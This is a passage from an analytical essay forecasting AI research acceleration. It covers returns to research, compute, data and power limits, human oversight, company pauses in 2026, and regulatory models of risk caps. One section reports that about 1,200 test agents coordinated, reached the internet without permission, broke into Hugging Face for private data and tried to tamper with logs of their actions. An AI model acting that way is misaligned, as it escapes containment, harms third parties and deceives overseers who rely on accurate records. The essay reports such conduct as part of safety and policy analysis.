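Later estimates by two researchers at Epoch AI support the same conclusion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared growth in published papers with growth in efficiency for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the most relevant field here, the 90 per cent credible interval was entirely above 1, at 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extended below 1, with lower ends of 0.73 and 0.38.

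Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable by averaging the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of software then rises in proportion to A^0.39, so each time A doubles, the growth rate is about 1.31 times as high and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it has recently for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

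This timetable is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate speed-up from the arrival of millions of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first doubling after full automation might take only a month. Progress could then be very fast even if r were below 1. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the next four doublings would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

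Even if r is slightly below 1, full automation could bring a year of very fast progress before the pace slowed, and AI would already be able to do the work of the people who build it.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall eventually, since a given set of chips can only do so much, but they see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. People are presumably the first animals on Earth able to do science, and AI systems would probably use far more computation in training than a human brain performs before adulthood. If there is much room for improvement, r could stay above 1 for many doublings. This argument makes an early end to the acceleration less likely, but it does not show that r starts above 1.

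### How far to trust the estimates of r

Almost all these figures come from similar data, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho and Whitfill are also much less confident in their estimates than those who cite them. They argue that both the data and the model are flawed.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort because it can miss relevant work in other fields. A count of papers about language, for example, leaves out computer vision research that contributed a lot to a technique language models use. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out university research. Including universities would probably raise r, since effort there has grown more slowly, so total effort would have grown less for the same progress. The data on progress are no better, because they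 give an average rate over several years and little indication of whether that rate changed.

When Ho and Whitfill instead measured effort at OpenAI by compute spending and staff numbers since late 2022, the result was less dramatic. In natural logs, compute spending grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. If compute counts for two thirds of the effort, r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues chose a similar value, 1, partly because both estimates use a tripling of efficiency each year. A forecaster who prefers company data to paper counts would therefore put r very close to the dividing line of 1.

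The biggest problem is that all these estimates come from a period when the number of chips multiplied, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth. If labour can only partly make up for missing experimental compute, the estimates are too high. A simple correction by Ho and Whitfill divides them all by three, putting every central estimate below 1. The right correction is unknown. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces compute and got inconclusive results. Under a formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, progress could still become about 30 times as fast.

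Chan and colleagues offer an argument for the value of labour that does not depend on r. They write that progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth of their present researchers, so many more researchers should speed it up. This would be convincing if adding researchers had as large an effect as removing them. But where researchers and experiments each limit the other, cutting researchers to a tenth can slow progress greatly while a tenfold increase speeds it up only a little.

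The timetable of 17 months depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, which implies that each researcher is more productive in a larger group. Most people would expect the opposite, since large groups duplicate work, and Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the things that could hold back an explosion. For example, halving both λ and β leaves r at about 1.4, but the pace of progress then takes about 32 months to rise tenfold. An estimate of r alone can therefore show that progress would accelerate, but not how soon.

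The formulas also set no minimum time for any step. By the end of the timetable, a doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months, so six or seven doublings would pass while one model was training. Eth and Davidson reply that companies would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Companies could also keep improving an existing model without training a new one. Both are possible, but a company that uses part of each gain to save time has less left for capability.

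Jones's model breaks down if the workforce grows fast enough. It implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the model on economies and industries where research grows by a few per cent a year, so any answer it gives for a workforce that grows a thousandfold is a guess.

It is also unclear whether more AI researchers are as useful as better ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2 would contribute very little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per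 cent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. If that result is general, running more copies on the same chips would add little to research. However, it comes from one run on one small problem, and a more capable model might not level off at the same point.

Models of full automation may undervalue intelligence because they treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, a gain in capability could add far more to research than these models allow, and the feedback loop could be stronger than any estimate based on the number of researchers.

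A strong loop might also improve AI at only some kinds of work. Finding better training algorithms provides quick, clear feedback, like mathematics or programming. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at such tasks while its usefulness in most other jobs improves at an ordinary pace. Since the ECI favours checkable tasks, a forecast in ECI points could come true without much change outside those fields. Narrow progress could still spread to other work, for example if the AI discovered a way for models to learn from much less data. Uneven progress could also produce a spurt that ends once AI has improved the parts of training it is good at.

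Ryan Greenblatt titled a post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, meaning an explosion driven by software alone. His estimate is reasonable given evidence for r both above and below 1, but it is the probability that such an explosion is technically feasible after full automation, not that it will happen by a given date.

The companies could collect better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They would also like a randomised trial that compares working with a more capable model to working with a less capable one, rather than working with AI to working without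 it. A company could run one by giving half its teams the new model a month before the rest, which would directly measure the value of an ECI point.

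## Physical and economic limits: compute, data, power and money

AI can increase some research inputs much faster than others. A company can start another thousand AI researchers within minutes if it has chips to run them on, but it may need years to build the data centre that holds the chips. How much the feedback loop can speed up progress therefore depends on how heavily research relies on the slower inputs.

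### Compute for experiments

Most of the compute used in AI research goes to experiments, which here means all training that does not directly produce a released model. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models.

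Experiments can take a large share of a company's resources without holding research back. Companies may run so many because computing is cheap compared with salaries. If so, a laboratory with more researchers could plan more carefully and run fewer. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far researchers can substitute for computing in this way. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

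Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing led companies to use more than 1 per cent more of it per employee, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations. They took staff numbers from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI, and prices from the chip rental market. They found some wages in financial statements and estimated the rest from job advertisements and salary websites.

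On this method σ was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu then counted how many full-size experiments a company could run. If its research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

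The table shows how much depends on this number. It uses the constant-elasticity formula, gives compute two thirds of the weight in research, and holds compute fixed.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 170 times | None |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.89 | 2.0 times | 5.6 times | 27 times |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

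If σ is above 1, full automation on a fixed stock of chips leads to self-sustaining acceleration whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration can be self-sustaining only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of people could produce self-sustaining acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year puts research compute at nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, because the statistical method would absorb the error. But the number of full-size experiments is exactly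 this ratio, so the second estimate concerns an input that never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously. They accept that the limited data would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments need this.

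Researchers rarely test an idea at full size. If a trial at a thousandth of the size reliably predicts the full-size result, the compute for one large experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for this, and a constant ability to extrapolate doesn't change their estimate of σ. But if AI researchers became steadily better at choosing small trials and interpreting the results, they could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips. A company could check this in its own records by counting how often a gain in a small model also appeared in a large one.

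Past progress suggests that small trials can badly underestimate the most important ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that others from the research literature added less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

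The missing gains seem to come from inventions that help more as models grow. The largest was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this widening gap to a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7. In total, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360, so all other changes together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

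If this is right, part of the measured rise in efficiency came from buying chips, and a forecast should not assume that efficiency would keep rising at the same rate without them. The finding also makes it harder to replace large experiments with small ones, since a researcher who compared the two designs only in tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed how much larger it becomes at scale.

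However, the factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Frontier models have many thousands of times more. The study also covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models arrived. Two large inventions in a decade are too few to show that the next one will depend on scale in the same way.

### Training time

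A new model cannot help with research until its training run ends. Companies could shorten their runs as algorithms improve faster, as Eth and Davidson suggest, but a shorter run uses less compute.

A lab could train a model for three months, or wait two months for better algorithms and then train for one month on the same chips. The shorter run would use a third of the computing. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by a factor of 1.2 in two months, so the shorter run has 40 per cent of the effective compute of the longer one. If algorithms improve six times as fast, the two runs have equal effective compute. If they improve ten times as fast, the shorter run has twice as much.

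Training time is therefore a weak limit on a doubling of progress and a stronger one on a tenfold rise, where companies would have to give up part of their computing to keep their models current. Training runs can also overlap. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months, so its researchers did not have to wait a full training period for each new model. A forecast can include these effects as a delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) leaves the delay out of its model for simplicity but notes that some delay is unavoidable.

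### Text, and tasks that can be checked

Under Chinchilla scaling, the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, so a run with four times the compute needs twice the text. Gundlach and colleagues cite training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, so the ideal amount of text doubles every year. People don't write twice as much every year, and companies have already used much of the text on the public internet.

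Better algorithms can make up for some of this shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. At the present rate of growth, a method that lets a model learn as much from half the text postpones a shortage by about a year. Whether that is enough depends on how fast such methods arrive, so a forecast that assumes faster algorithmic progress should also assume that data will last longer.

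Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, namely tasks that a model can attempt many times, with a reliable way to score each attempt. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program against its tests within seconds, but checking whether a research plan was wise may take months of experiments. AI systems can build many of the quickly checked tasks themselves, and already do so in company laboratories. However, a model trained with a poor automatic check learns to satisfy the check and neglect its purpose. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with parts of AI research where results are easy to verify, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

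A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that the only possible limit was data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". That ceiling would probably be higher for mathematics and programming than for judgement about research, and this difference could produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Compute also limits how long reinforcement learning can keep growing quickly. While it takes 1 per cent of a company's training compute, the company can expand it tenfold with little effect on the total. Once it takes half, it can at most double before it uses the whole budget, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's benchmark scores up to October 2026 show no such slowdown, but they measure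 something else, and the prediction period has more than a year left.

### Chips, memory, power and money

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Each chip also needs fast memory beside it, most of which three manufacturers supply, and a building with electricity and cooling. A shortage of any of these leaves the others idle, so a forecast should use the growth rate of the scarcest part. An average would hide the bottleneck.

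Memory could slow AI systems that do research even more than it slows training. A running model has to stay in memory, along with the text that each copy is working on, and an agent on a long research task accumulates a lot of text. Manufacturers can expand production, but a new factory takes years to build. If memory became the scarcest part, companies could make models smaller or have more copies share the same hardware, so the slowdown would be gradual.

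Power is harder to expand quickly. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much computing per unit of electricity each year. AI's electricity use would then have to grow 2.4-fold a year, or about 13-fold in three years. The early growth is possible because AI starts from a small share of the world's supply. Later, each doubling would need as much new generation and as many new power lines as all the earlier doublings combined.

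Data centres also need local permission. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, and a local council can refuse or delay a site. One refusal delays a company by some months while it looks for another site. If many councils refuse at once, the company may have to build far from good grid connections, where power is harder to get. These delays tend to occur together, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident that compute stays on schedule.

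The larger the data centre, the earlier a company has to order its parts and commit its money. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these growing lead times would slow the growth of compute. A good idea from an AI can let a company run a software experiment a week sooner, but it cannot make up for failing to order a power station three years ago.

The last of these limits is money. A September 2025 article in The Information described OpenAI's plans as a "$350 billion computing cost problem". If a company spending $50 billion a year on compute tripled its budget annually, it would spend about $4 trillion in the fourth year after that, more than a tenth of the output of the United States. As prices fall, spending can grow more slowly than compute, but no company can triple its budget every year for long without taking a noticeable share of the economy. Companies would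 reach this limit in years, or sooner if investors lost confidence.

### How slower compute growth delays a forecast

Whitfill and colleagues turn a slowdown in compute into a delay in METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that experiments alone drive the gains in efficiency. In growth rates, their model becomes:

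growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Accounting for human researchers reduces this slowdown only slightly, from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with almost the same methods throughout. The horizon rose with compute roughly as the theoretical model requires over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening among the largest models. They call the evidence limited.

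They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, as reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend alone suggests. If the flattening among large models is real, the delays are longer, and even AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

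The dates already look too late. The best models had reached time horizons of about 16 hours by May 2026, so they needed only 3.4 more doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. As a rough illustration, that takes until spring 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling, and until spring 2027 at 3.5 months. Both dates come before the projected slowdown could have much effect. Reaching a month at higher reliability would take longer. If horizons at 80 per cent success remain about a tenth as long, as they were for Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding dates are spring 2030 and spring 2028. A slowdown after 2028 would therefore mostly delay AI that people can trust with long tasks, which is also the kind that research needs most.

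A more serious problem for the strict link between compute and progress is that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled, even though METR was confident that the company's training compute had not started growing faster. The model of Whitfill and colleagues can produce that result only if experimental compute grew much faster. They say their model excludes an explosion driven by software because it gives labour no role. The model works best as the slow end of a forecast, in which AI researchers can do little without more chips.

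Suppose growth in training compute slows from 4.5-fold a year to 3.3-fold, the growth rate of the chip supply. On the more generous assumption, algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year anyway, and total progress slows by about 12 per cent. At the slow end, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, and total progress falls by about 21 per cent. Both losses are small compared with the doubling that METR measured, so a slowdown of this size would still allow a moderate takeoff.

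*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. METR also thought AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed the trend up again.

### Revenue that buys more compute

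Revenue from better AI can pay to relieve some of these shortages. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Its revenue had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold to 4-fold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth had.

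Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out in 2026 how such an economic loop combines with the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues apply their result to AI companies. With data left out, and with gains in efficiency counted as equal to gains in training compute, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration simplifies to:

L + m × (1 + r × s) > 1

L is the strength of the research loop. The new term m is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective training compute rises by 1 per cent, and s is the share of research effort that comes from compute. Extra revenue pays for larger training runs, represented by the 1 inside the brackets, and for experiments and AI researchers that find better algorithms, represented by r × s.

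For example, if r is 1, s is two thirds and L is 0.4, in line with METR's findings at Anthropic, the sum passes 1 when m is above 0.36. In 2025 revenue grew 4.7-fold, or 1.55 in natural logarithms, while effective training compute grew by about 2.6 on the same scale. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, m was 0.6 and the sum is 1.4. If they caused half of it, and the rest would have come from new customers anyway, the sum is 0.9. With revenue, a research loop that is too weak by itself might therefore sustain an acceleration, depending on why customers are spending more.

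The condition favors the economic loop by assuming that investment rises in step with revenue and that chips don't become more expensive. One company can buy more without raising prices, but when all of them do, they bid up the price of chips, memory and power. The condition also doesn't specify how long the loop takes, although revenue becomes compute only after chips are manufactured and data centers are built. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this friction as an adjustment cost. Investors in the model respond to progress in AI, but they pay extra to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly.

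Customers and researchers also compete for the chips a company already has. In 10 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers raised this conflict as a reason for a company to keep its best models to itself. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If that were generally true, a company would want to move chips from customers to research, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips, though investors could make up the shortfall for a time.

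An acceleration funded by revenue would still depend on new data centres, so it would be slower than one driven by software alone, and outsiders could see much of it coming in company accounts and building permits. Some formal models of automated research leave out part of this competition for hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly excludes shortages of training or experimental compute. Forecasters who use such a model's condition for an explosion would need to account for those shortages separately.

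### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR looked for these limits from inside a frontier company and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see which ones METR considered or how close any of them came to being a major obstacle.

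The finding fits most of the evidence above, because power, capital and slower chip growth are mainly limits for 2028 and later. It carries more weight for chips and electricity, because a company has to arrange most of next year's supply in advance, and people with access to its plans are well placed to notice a shortage. Discoveries can't be arranged in the same way, so shortages of good experiments, or of tasks with reliable checks, could appear with little warning. They would be most likely in a year when AI made researchers much more productive.

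METR's conclusion also concerns one company while it was growing unusually fast. Anthropic can get more chips by outbidding its rivals even if total supply falls short of expectations, but the leading companies as a group cannot. A forecaster asked about the best model from any company could reasonably assume no severe shortage through late 2027, then assign slower compute growth a probability that rises each year after that.

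## How human oversight limits the pace, and whether it holds

Until 2028, chips, power and money are unlikely to slow AI research much, so the tightest limit may be the people who direct and check the work. They set priorities, approve training runs, review code and results, monitor AI agents, and decide when to release a model, all of which takes time. A company can also slow its work on purpose, by pausing training or holding back a model. A forecaster should model the two separately, because routine oversight limits the speed of every project, while a pause removes a certain number of days from the year.

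In September 2026 OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it. At Anthropic, people still led about three quarters of the research in August. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI, which leaves them more output to check.

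Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Suppose a person needs two hours to check one day of an agent's work. Checking three days of work would then take six hours of an eight-hour day, and checking a fourth would fill it. To use more agents after that, the company would have to speed up checks, add reviewers or accept unchecked work.

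### The ceiling that people set

In the ten-day research cycle, people spent two days deciding what to try and one day reviewing the result. Suppose AI made everything in the cycle instant except one day of human decisions and one day of human review. The cycle would then take two days, so research could go at most 5 times as fast. If the company also let AI make the decisions, the limit would rise to 10 times.

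| Human time left in the cycle | Ceiling if all else is instant | Ceiling if experiments still take 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day deciding, 1 day reviewing | 5 times | 2 times |
| 1 day reviewing | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Half a day reviewing | 20 times | 2.9 times |
| None | No ceiling | 3.3 times |

A company gains more from removing people from decisions when the rest of the research process is fast. Giving AI the last day of decisions makes research 25 per cent faster when experiments take three days, but would double its speed if experiments were instant. A shortage of experimental compute therefore gives oversight some protection, and a company that overcomes the shortage will feel more pressure to remove people.

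More reviewers would let the company run more projects at once, but each project would still have to wait for its own review. This wait matters when one experiment depends on the result of another. People who can judge frontier research are also scarce.

Overall progress would speed up less than research. With the growth rates used earlier for algorithms and compute, making research 5 times as fast would make overall progress about 2.7 times as fast, and making research 10 times as fast would make overall progress about 4.8 times as fast. Both results fall within the sample question's range of 1.5 to 10, so a moderate takeoff is possible even with a full day of human review in every cycle.

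### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures. In July it gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

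OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked the company's new safeguards to this incident and to early evidence about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October.

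Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

| Brake | Date | Length |
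|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for deployment | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Open-ended; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |
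| Anthropic waits before a new model helps to improve later ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days |

These delays are small next to the acceleration METR measured. If a company running at 1.9 times its old pace lost six weeks of progress in a year, it would still average about 1.7 times its old pace for the year. The true loss is probably smaller, because researchers keep finding better methods while they wait. Amodei nonetheless called six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could put Anthropic behind its competitors without much effect on the best model available.

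Permanent safeguards also take resources. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that figure applied to all of a company's computing, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less work. But when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, growth makes up for the loss in less than two months.

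### Thresholds, waiting periods and outside evaluators

A capability threshold commits a company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The rating for AI self-improvement bears more directly on a takeoff. OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models, released earlier in the year, reached High in that category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, making it the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. The rating does not mean that AI now runs OpenAI's research. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tests behind it, which include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed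 and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. The newsletter considers the jump in scores on the second test huge.

The rating did not stop the release either. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of the model, it evaluated the model's behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Such a threshold slows progress only by the time it takes to put the safeguards in place.

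A waiting period limits speed more directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait.

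A 90-day wait allows at most about four turns of the feedback loop a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. How much this matters depends on the loop strength, L. If L is below 1, a fixed wait delays progress in reaching its steady pace but does not change that pace, because the slightly older models doing the research are improving at the same rate as the new ones. The rule would therefore slow a moderate takeoff only a little. It would slow a runaway severely, since in Eth and Davidson's fastest example software doubles four times in 44 days, which is less than one 60-day wait. The rule's weak point is the word "significantly", because a company might bring in many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

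Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in September and says the work has begun. The evaluators may not slow research, but they could report whether people still direct it. The public would learn less if the company could redact their findings, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

OpenAI proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published within hours of Amodei's second essay. The proposal asks for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. It would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity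 is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which have driven much recent progress. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled whether such rules would let a regulator promise to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI's development (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control.

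The model covers one laboratory, which divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability and 5 per cent to safety. It then takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, and the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not measurements. The monthly risk is:

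monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × pace) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of moving forward, but not the danger from the model already in use. Pausing therefore helps mainly if the laboratory uses the time to add to its safety knowledge.

The regulator wants to keep the hazard near 1 per cent a month and delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this limit, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing is devoted to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of allowed delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no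 policy could meet both goals.

The "learn-then-replay" policy comes close to this limit. The laboratory first puts all its computing into safety, then follows its original development path after a delay. Its computing capacity doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. In the strictest version, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the first phase can be shortened to 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

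As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these percentages are illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. The estimated cost to the company is also probably too low, because computing power in the model keeps doubling even while the laboratory serves no customers. Real companies need revenue or patient investors to buy the chips.

A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country that starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the rival needs 12 months to catch up. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests before the rival catches up.

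In this model, a domestic rule that caps monthly risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are very capable and a racing rival can catch up. A rule that makes researchers use older models has the same effect. The AI Futures Project's example of such a rule has a lag of nine months, so the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would presumably do less such harm.

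If both countries pause, each must be able to detect a secret advance and respond in time. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier faster every month. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. In the example, an agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. That rises to 25.5 months if both sides do verified safety research, and to 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. The exact durations depend on assumed national payoffs, but the conclusion that a pause gets harder to police as computing capacity grows is more robust.

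### Agents that exceed their authority

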